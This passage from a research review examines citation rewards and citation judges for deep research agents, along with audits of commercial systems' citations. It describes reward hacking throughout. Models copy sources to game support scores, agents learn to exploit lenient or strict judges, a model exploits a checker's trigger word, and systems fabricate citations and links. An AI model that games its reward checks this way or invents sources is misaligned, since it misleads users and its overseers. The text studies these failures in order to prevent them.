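The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the model hardly answered anything, so the error rate is meaningful only alongside the amount of supported content. ASC was the only method that improved both for every model on every set.

Removing a test from ASC led to more of the shortcut it was meant to prevent. Without the copy test, copied text rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent. Without the vacuity test, empty sentences became more common and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, doubled from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. Keeping the credits but giving each whole answer a single advantage raised the error rate on four of the five sets.

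They also had two human annotators check one randomly chosen authored sentence from each of 250 answers by Llama-3.1-8B to ELI5 questions, and one from each of its answers after ASC training. The annotators did not know which sentences came from the trained model. They found 33.2 percent of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8 percent of the trained model's, a drop of about a quarter. Gemma's judgements for the same model and questions showed a drop of 38 percent. The sampling differed, so the two drops are not strictly comparable, but the human check suggests that the improvement is real and perhaps smaller than the automatic score indicates.

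The evidence that readers would prefer the new answers is weaker. The annotators compared 75 pairs of whole answers and chose ASC's in 22 and the original model's in 12, with ties in the rest. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. Two judge models also picked neither side clearly more often. When the annotators compared ASC's answers with those from GRPO with the KL penalty, they chose ASC's 28 times and GRPO's 14 times.

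ASC also made the models less likely to say that the passages lacked an answer. When the original models refused to answer, the judge agreed in 85.4 percent of cases that the passages didn't answer the question. The models trained with ASC answered most of those questions anyway. Few sentences in their answers were unfaithful to the passages, but the judge still preferred the refusals overall, with ASC winning only 32.3 percent of 181 comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. A research agent trained this way might fill a report with supported facts that don't answer the question, when it should report that it found no evidence.

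The models received their passages and gave no citations, so the results don't show whether ASC would help a deep research agent find good sources or attach each one to the right claim. In deep research, each rollout retrieves different passages, so a sentence could earn more credit than one in another rollout because the search was better, even if the writing was not. The copy test only matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The trained models didn't exploit this loophole much. They wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations.

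### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, recommend that models copy from their sources to reduce hallucinations. They point out that models sometimes rely on what they learned in training over the passages they are given, and can introduce errors when they rephrase a source. Quoting avoids the rephrasing and shows the reader the evidence directly. They began with the RAGTruth collection, which Pham and colleagues also used, and likewise found that models that copied more made fewer errors.

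Long and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to copy. In the strictest, the model selects relevant sentences from the passages and puts them in order. A looser one lets it add short transitions between the copied sentences. In the most flexible, a reviewer model criticizes each draft until it copies enough while remaining relevant and fluent. They then filtered the answers for support, relevance and fluency, and used those that passed as the preferred examples in DPO.

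Three models trained this way on only 365 examples beat the best alternative method by 12.2 to 24.5 points on FaithEval, a test in which the passages contradict known facts and the correct answer is whatever the passages state. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest lead, scoring 92.6 percent compared with 68.1 percent for the best alternative.

This is good evidence that training on copied answers makes a model follow its sources, but the test also rewards it for following false ones. If a passage wrongly gave 1919 as the opening year of Marrowby's zone, the test would count 1919 as correct. This behaviour may suit a clinician who needs to know exactly what a guideline recommends, but it could lead an agent that reads whatever a web search returns to repeat its sources' errors more faithfully.

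The prompting experiments also show that copied words don't guarantee an accurate answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the version with short transitions scored 82.0 on automatic checks of support, compared with 70.7 for a conventional prompt. But a judge model that compared answers for distortions and false causal claims rated it lower, at 1,387 against 1,536 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. Two of the other three models showed the same reversal. The transitions may be responsible. If an answer copies "The zone opened in 2019" and "Asthma admissions fell by 12 percent" and joins them with "as a result", it adds a causal claim that neither source makes. A checker could easily miss that claim because nearly all the words come from the sources. The version with a reviewer beat the conventional prompt on both measures for all four models.

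The two groups largely agree that copying increases support, but they differ on what the answer is for. If one passage contains the whole answer, a relevant quotation is often the best reply, and Pham and colleagues accept that plain support rewards suit applications that need quotations. But people ask for a research report partly because no single source answers their question, so the report has to compare studies and draw conclusions that may appear in none of them. A reward that makes these comparisons and conclusions riskier than copied sentences discourages the work that readers wanted. The evidence for copying comes mainly from short questions about supplied passages, so it doesn't establish that copying would improve research reports.

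### Penalizing copying in DR Tulu

Shao and colleagues note that a deep research agent can raise its citation precision by copying text verbatim, and they suggest using negative criteria to discourage this. But their experiment with such criteria targeted irrelevant Python code, and copying would be harder to detect.

DR Tulu's rubric judge doesn't see the retrieved text, so it could recognize copying only by the answer's style, unless the criterion quoted the retrieved passage. The training program keeps a new criterion only if the reports score differently on it, so it would drop a criterion against copying if every report copied, which is when the agent would need it most.

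A criterion that did survive would resemble the copy penalty in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. DR Tulu's rubric would penalize the agent for responding to it by refusing to answer, but the agent could still switch to close paraphrase. CaRR's check that supported facts lead to the final answer discourages collecting irrelevant facts, but not copying.

### Whether fake citations are reward hacking

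A model that copies raises its score with real evidence. A model without access to sources could instead invent them, if whoever scores its answers likes citations and doesn't look them up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this explanation for fake citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model.

He compared versions of the same models saved at four stages of development. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training then adds supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and, in most cases, reinforcement learning. The main analysis covered 12 versions from three families with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and a later analysis added three more.

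Each version answered 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions asked for well-known sources, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for sources that do not exist. Each question came with four prompts:

- the question alone;
- a request for at least two citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation;
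- a request for a longer answer, without any mention of sources.

Naboulsi made four main predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most on questions about obscure sources. | Not supported |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models. | Supported |
| A model's internal activity reveals which of its citations are fabricated. | Supported in a smaller model than planned |
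| A judge that sees only surface features of the citations prefers post-trained answers. | Supported, mainly because those answers cite more |

The prediction about obscure sources was the most specific test of reward hacking. If models invent citations only because they can't recall a real one, they should do so about equally for obscure and nonexistent sources. Naboulsi expected a model trained towards fabrication to behave differently on obscure sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final ones, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known sources. The first analysis had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, but the larger one, which had an 83 percent chance,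 still found none.

Most of the increase in fabrication had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models at that stage and 17 times after preference optimization, and rose no further by the end of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains models to imitate examples and uses no reward, so reward hacking can't directly explain most of the increase.

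The base models' low rate is also misleading because they rarely cited anything. Only 5.3 percent of the answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76 percent from its final version.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for citations, their estimated fabrication rate rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent. In base models it fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, so the changes in the two groups differed by 47.8 points. With the three added model versions, the difference was 41.5 points, and the only base model among the three reacted to the request much as post-trained models did. Asking for a longer answer raised fabrication in post-trained models to only 45.5 percent, so length doesn't explain the effect.

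A model that has learned to follow instructions, and can't look anything up, may invent two sources because someone asked for two. Naboulsi accepts that his study can't distinguish such obedience from reward hacking, because he never changed a reward during training. Pham and colleagues did change rewards, so their experiments are stronger evidence of reward hacking, although they concern copying rather than invention.

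A reward that doesn't check whether sources exist could encourage fabrication, as Naboulsi's test of a superficial judge shows. The judge was a simple model trained to tell post-trained answers from base ones by features such as the number of citations and whether author names looked plausible, with no check that the sources were real. On a model family it had not seen, it scored the post-trained answer higher in 86 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 percent, close to chance. DR Tulu's formatting reward has the same weakness on a small scale.

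The exact rates of fabrication are uncertain. A language model with web access classified most of the citations, and its strictness changed partway through the study. As a check, Naboulsi labelled 150 citations himself, but no second person repeated the labelling. The study's process had flagged 78 percent of the citations he considered fabricated, and he agreed with 78 percent of its flags. The effect of asking for citations is more certain, because it was still large, at 33.5 points, when he applied the original procedure without later corrections.

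The models in this study cited sources from memory, so the results don't apply directly to agents that search. The rewards for DR Tulu and CaRR check citations against what the agent retrieved, which makes invented sources one of the easiest citation failures to prevent.

Under pressure to cite, an agent that can search might instead attach a real page that doesn't support its claim. The study offers no evidence on this, because its judging process never classified a citation as a real source that fails to support the claim. Naboulsi suggests repeating the experiment with models that can search. To test reward hacking as well, researchers would need to train two copies of such an agent, rewarding one for the number of its citations and the other for how well they support its claims.

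## Tests of the models that judge citations

In all these training experiments except AttriCite, a judge or checker model decides which claims earn credit. If the judge is often wrong, its errors distort what the agent learns, and a benchmark that uses a similar judge may not reveal the problem. Pham and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their models with checkers they had not used in training. Researchers can also test the judge itself.

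### Measuring a judge's errors

In the usual test, people label each claim as supported or unsupported by its cited source, and researchers compare the judge's verdicts with these labels. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects.

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If sources support 90 of 100 claims, a judge that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but detects no errors. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

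$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often "supported" appears in each. For the judge that accepts everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

Kappa varies widely even within one field. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, gives a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for answering legal questions, gives only 0.275 between its citation checker and two law-trained annotators. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed on which of four labels to give it. The annotators also worked from claims that the tool had extracted, so the test couldn't detect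 claims it had missed. Because the two tests used different labels and samples, their kappas don't show which judge is better, but developers can't assume that a good result for one judge applies to another.

### What each error teaches an agent

Suppose researchers test two judges on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. The lenient judge's only errors are accepting 10 unsupported claims, and the strict judge's only errors are rejecting 10 supported ones. Both are 95 percent accurate, with a kappa of 0.90.

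If the errors are random, the two judges are equally useful for training on average. A supported claim earns 1 from the lenient judge and an unsupported one 0.1. The strict judge gives 0.9 and 0. In both cases, the agent gains 0.9 by finding support. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, write this difference as:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

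where $\rho^{+}$ is the false acceptance rate and $\rho^{-}$ the false rejection rate. A smaller $J$ means slower learning, and at zero the reward carries no information about support.

A language model's errors usually follow a pattern, however. Suppose that the lenient judge's 10 errors were all claims citing a long page on the right topic, and that the strict judge's 10 were all claims combining two studies. The reward in this table is the share of an agent's claims that the judge accepts:

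| Judge | Claims before training | Reward | What the agent learns | Reward after training | Supported claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 supported, 4 unsupported with short sources | 0.6 | To cite long pages for the 4 unsupported claims | 1.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Strict | 6 from single studies, 4 combining two studies, all supported | 0.6 | To leave out the 4 combined claims | 1.0 | 6 of 6 |

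The lenient judge originally accepted one unsupported claim in ten, but it now accepts every unsupported claim this agent writes. Training with the strict judge has led the agent to omit comparisons between studies. A new test on the agent's reports would find no errors by the strict judge, because the reports no longer contain the claims it wrongly rejected.

Experiments in mathematics and coding, where researchers can check answers independently, support this distinction. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop progress or destroy accuracy. They summarize an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6 percent of the problems right, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained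 with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how a weaker judge affects training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, each with three tests to pass, much like a rubric with three criteria. In some runs, a judge model read the program and predicted the test results instead of running the tests. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 on the real tests. The trained model's best score was 0.900 when training used those tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had only one run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of error lowered the scores.

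In the same setting, Plesner and colleagues also reversed 10 percent of the true test results at random. The best score was 0.891 when they reversed all the results for a problem together, and 0.854 when they reversed results individually. Reversing all the results for a problem occasionally trains the model in the wrong direction, but scattered errors distort GRPO's comparison between attempts for most problems. A citation judge that makes different errors on each report may therefore do more harm than its overall error rate suggests.

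### Eight judges on one report

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested judges on citations like those of deep research agents. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from black holes to sourdough baking, with sources for its claims. Then they altered about 60 percent of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a page on the wrong topic. This gave 624 claim-citation pairs.

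For each pair, the judge had to decide whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions in total. One altered claim described the Taylor series, which is used to approximate functions, as a finite sum. The cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the source was relevant but did not support the claim.

Six models together produced the first labels. A human reviewer then checked them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. By the final labels, 79.3 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4 percent supported the claim. In the table, F1 combines the share of accepted citations that were valid with the share of valid citations that the judge accepted. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

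| Judge | Cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
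| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that judging citations does not require the most expensive model. On relevance, GPT-5-mini clearly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 14 times as much. On factual support, the 95 percent intervals of all eight judges overlapped. The judges may still differ in how well they assess support, because they all judged the same pairs and a pair-by-pair comparison could detect smaller differences.

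Whether any of these judges is good enough for training depends on which kind of errors it makes. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same F1 and kappa on factual support, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3 percent of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0 percent. The published figures also imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with about 2 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent trained with one of these judges could learn quite different habits from an agent trained with the other.

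The effect of these errors also depends on what share of a report's claims the sources support. About 43 percent of the citations GPT-5.4-mini accepted on this benchmark lacked support, because the sources supported so few of the claims. If sources supported 80 percent of a report's claims, the same error rates would leave only about 4 percent of the accepted citations without support.

All eight judges accepted fewer sources as relevant than were labeled relevant. The strictest accepted 42.9 percent of sources, so it must have rejected at least 46 percent of those labeled relevant. Unclear instructions may explain part of this. The judges were told to consider whether a page gave supporting information for the claim, so a judge that rejected the calculus textbook as irrelevant could have been following instructions.

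Leung and colleagues advise developers to worry more about how strict the judges are than about whether they miss fabrications. The judges caught between about 86 and nearly 100 percent of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. But about 40 percent of the claims were unaltered, and only 18.4 percent of the pairs counted as supported, so more than half of the unaltered claims apparently lacked support. The detection rates don't include these unsupported claims, which are probably closer to the errors that agents make than the altered claims are.

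The labels may favour GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, since both were on the council that produced the first labels. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on support. On the decisions that the human reviewer had to settle, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. That comparison disadvantages council members, since at least one of them must have been wrong in every such case. Opus's lead on the full set is therefore weak evidence that it is the best judge of support.

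Leung and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce errors. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models shared so many errors that their combined votes were worth only about two independent ones.

### The judges that trained CaRR and DR Tulu

The benchmark did not include the judges used to train CaRR's agents or DR Tulu. CaRR used DeepSeek-V3.2 as its judge, and Zhang and colleagues manually checked its verdicts on 10 rollouts. It made three errors on 128 names (97.7 percent correct) and eight on 164 statements (95.1 percent correct).

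If the 164 verdicts were independent, the judge's true accuracy on statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because statements from the same rollout share sources and writing style. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors were unsupported statements the judge accepted and how many were supported statements it rejected. If 33 of the statements lacked support, the judge could have made eight errors while accepting anywhere from none to 24 percent of those 33.

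The more serious limitation is that all 10 rollouts came from the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The check therefore shows only that the judge was mostly accurate at the start of that training. The agent then trained on the judge's verdicts and could have learned to write statements that the judge wrongly accepts. C-GRPO limits the benefit of doing so because a wrong final answer earns no reward, but a correct answer with poor evidence could still earn a higher reward this way.

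Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that recognized 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. They also note that nobody has directly measured how often models in training discover wrong answers that a judge accepts and a fixed test would miss. For CaRR, researchers could repeat the manual check on rollouts from several points in training, focusing on those with the highest rewards.

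Shao and colleagues tested the effect of a weaker judge in a second training run. Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from, replaced the GPT models that judged the reports and citations and wrote the evolving criteria. They compared the two agents after 1,000 steps, a quarter of the way through DR Tulu's main run. The citation reward had been active for the first 650 steps of both runs.

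| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| Trained with GPT judge and criteria | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Trained with Qwen3-8B judge and criteria | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

The published averages show gains of 5.7 points with the GPT models as judges and 4.4 with Qwen3-8B. But the four scores after fine-tuning average 54.5, which is higher than the published average and would make the gains 5.1 and 3.9. In both calculations, the agent improved about three-quarters as much with Qwen3-8B, a much weaker judge. Shao and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a strong proprietary model.

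The Qwen3-8B run almost exactly matched the GPT run on ScholarQA-CS2, the only one of these scores that includes citations, but it gained less than half as much on the other three, and almost nothing on DeepResearch Bench. This could mean that a small model can judge citations adequately but is worse at recognizing good content. Separate citation scores would help test this.

Because of its limited context length, Qwen3-8B wrote the evolving criteria from the final reports alone, whereas GPT-4.1 had also seen what the agent retrieved. This difference in input could account for some of the difference in results. The agent had also already learned from GPT-5's examples during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a small judge could train an agent without help from a stronger model.

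DR Tulu lost less with its 8-billion-parameter judge than the Python model did with its 4-billion-parameter one. Predicting a program's output may be harder than comparing a claim with a passage, which would explain why a small judge did better in DR Tulu. But the models, tasks and judges all differed, and neither comparison repeated the training with the weaker judge.

### When the labels are wrong

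All the judge tests depend on human labels, which can also be wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often specialists make mistakes when checking deep research reports. The task was to judge whether a claim agrees with the published literature, which is harder than judging whether one cited page supports it.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published peer-reviewed work as first author. Each specialist posed research questions in their own field, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The reports came from deep research agents by OpenAI and Google and from an open agent. The researchers hid some claims whose accuracy they already knew among the claims to be checked. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained planted errors, such as an invented reference or a reversed cause and effect.

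Without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84 percent by rejecting every hidden claim, so they probably accepted many of the planted errors. Their score reflects unusually difficult work, since one claim can take hours to check and a report may contain hundreds.

The researchers then revised the labels by a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

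1. A checking agent assesses each claim and compares its verdict with the current label.
2. Where they differ, the agent submits its verdict with evidence and an explanation.
3. The specialist compares this with the existing explanation and changes the label only if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 percent. In the first round, specialists who had been wrong accepted a correction from an agent that was right about 80 percent of the time, and specialists who had been right kept their answer about 83 percent of the time when the agent was wrong, so they did not simply defer to the agents. This is good evidence that specialists judge claims more reliably when they can examine evidence someone else has gathered.

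Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test automatic checkers on 621 claims. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. FIRE was the most accurate of the traditional checkers, which compare claims with search snippets, and GPT-Researcher the most accurate of the earlier research agents. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1:

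| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that the labels mark as supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. GPT-Researcher rejected almost no supported claims, but its figures imply that it also accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. As a training reward, it would do little to discourage an agent from making false claims. DeepFact-Eval was much stricter but still accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose to 87.2 percent.

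DeepFact-Eval also helped revise the labels used to test it, as the checking agent in the second and third rounds, so those labels may reflect its biases. The hidden claims reduce this concern because their correct labels were fixed in advance. On two existing benchmarks that DeepFact-Eval had not helped label, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it matched the original labels in 84.6 and 82.0 percent of cases. Those figures rose to 94.7 and 93.0 percent after the researchers reviewed the disagreements. However, they did not review the cases where DeepFact-Eval matched the original label, so the review could raise the score but not lower it.

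DeepFact-Eval would also be expensive to use as a reward. For a single training question, checking eight reports with 30 claims each would cost about $278, or about $50 if the claims were checked ten at a time. DR Tulu's citation judge is much cheaper because it reads only the passages the agent has retrieved and cited, but those passages may not show that a source is wrong.

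## How well finished systems' citations hold up

Researchers have also checked the citations of finished systems, including commercial products. In systems from 2025 and the first half of 2026, most links worked and led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not support the claim. These measurements show which failures a citation reward would still need to reduce. They are much weaker evidence of whether such rewards work, because commercial developers mostly do not disclose how they trained their agents.

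### Whether the cited page exists

A program can test whether a link works without a judge model. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by automatically requesting every cited page. They counted a link as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond, unless the site was only blocking automated requests. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and otherwise concluded that the system had probably invented the link.

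They began with reports that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had collected for *DeepResearch Bench*:

| System | Links | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with a search tool | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The eight models in the last row search the web but don't carry out long research. They include versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. The table's links total 23,269, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090.

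Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than simpler systems, with a combined rate of 10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' combined rate mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the simpler systems did on average.

The researchers also describe their rates of invented pages as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it. Some of the stale pages may have gone offline only after a system cited them.

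A second set contained 168,021 links from newer models' answers to specialists' questions in 32 fields. The dead-link rate was 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In medicine, the rates were 17.4, 7.1 and 5.3 percent. Claude's rate there was more than four times its rate in mathematics. All three models had a search tool. Models without one do much worse. Rao and colleagues cite a medical audit by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which only 40 to 70 percent of such models' links were valid.

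The researchers also built a short program called urlhealth that an agent can use to test its links before it finishes an answer. They gave it to the same three models on 435 of the questions. They report that the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude.

The detailed results are less impressive, at least for GPT-5.1, with 0.6 percent of its links classified as stale and another 1.8 percent as probably invented. The program also couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of each model's links. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. If that share held for every model, about 5 percent of GPT-5.1's links would still be dead, along with 3 percent of Claude's and 2 percent of Gemini's. GPT-5.1 also cited 11 pages per question with the program, down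 from 46 in the earlier test, so it may have dropped many sources instead of replacing them.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, gained less from the same program. It ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5 percent of its final links were dead.

Despite these reservations, dead links are the easiest citation failure to reduce without training. A developer can test links automatically or restrict an agent to citing pages it has opened. A citation reward is more useful for reducing failures that these simple measures can't catch.

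### Whether the page supports the claim

In 2025, Du and colleagues tested four commercial agents on 100 questions. They used a judge model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in the agents' reports. Roughly, a citation counted as effective if the page supported the claim.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 42.3 |
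| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 48.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 47.0 |

The two agents with the best reports had the least accurate citations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool had the most accurate citations of all the systems tested, at 94.0 percent, and the lowest report quality score, at 28.5.

A later test produced much lower figures. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models in one agent of their own, with the same instructions and a web search tool. Their results therefore describe the models, not the companies' deep research products. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and tested the links. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for eight of the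 models, published in May 2026:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
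| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only clicked the links and glanced at the pages would think nearly all these citations were sound. Typically, a bad citation links to a page on the right topic that lacks the cited fact, like a report on Marrowby's low-emission zone that doesn't contain the asthma figure. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

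Some of the apparent failures may come from how the program assigned citations. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had not meant it to cover. The judge also scored each citation separately. If a sentence combined findings from two studies and cited both, neither page alone would support it, so both citations could fail.

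Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but each model probably answered about 30. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several of these shares are impossible with 130 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on an agent's searching from 2 to 150 tool calls. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The researchers suggest that the models became overloaded with information.

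That explanation is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also make more claims, and more specific ones, which are harder to support. The researchers give no sample sizes for this experiment, so the high starting rates may be based on very few citations (78.6 percent could be 11 out of 14). More searching also doesn't always mean worse support. The C-GRPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained made more tool calls than agents trained on correct answers alone, and their sources supported a larger share of their statements.

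*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, tests something different. It has 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity's users, and experts wrote a rubric for each one with help from a language model. An average rubric has about 39 criteria, of which 20 or 21 concern facts the report should state and about 5 concern citations to primary sources. The scores are weighted shares of the available credit:

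| System | Citation quality | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research (December 2025) | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research with o3 (June 2025) | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research with o4-mini (June 2025) | 42.5% | 39.7% |
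| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 42.1% | 46.7% |

A report loses credit for factual accuracy when it leaves out a required fact, not only when it states a false one. The citation criteria mostly concern whether the report cites the sources an expert expected, so an agent could cite a good newspaper article that fully supports its claim and still miss the credit for citing the original study. The top row therefore doesn't show that a third of the citations failed or that a third of the facts were false.

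Perplexity's system came first on Perplexity's own benchmark, so the result calls for some caution. But the developers sent a task back for revision whenever their agent scored above 90 percent on it, which should have made the test harder for that agent. The choice of judge changed the scores far more than the ranking. The best overall score was 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4 with GPT-5.2, but the same system came first both times.

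*DRACO* also gives overall scores for law and medicine. Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 percent in law and 80.5 percent in medicine, compared with 66.7 and 65.0 percent for OpenAI's agent with o3. Only about three criteria per task in these fields concern citations, so a lawyer who needs every cited case to support the argument can't rely much on a high overall score.

### Where errors enter a report

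A failed citation in a finished report could come from a poor search summary or from the last edit, because many open systems pass information through several language models with different roles. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarizes their text. A researcher combines this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report from the notes. Some systems add a planner, or a reporter that writes one chapter at a time.

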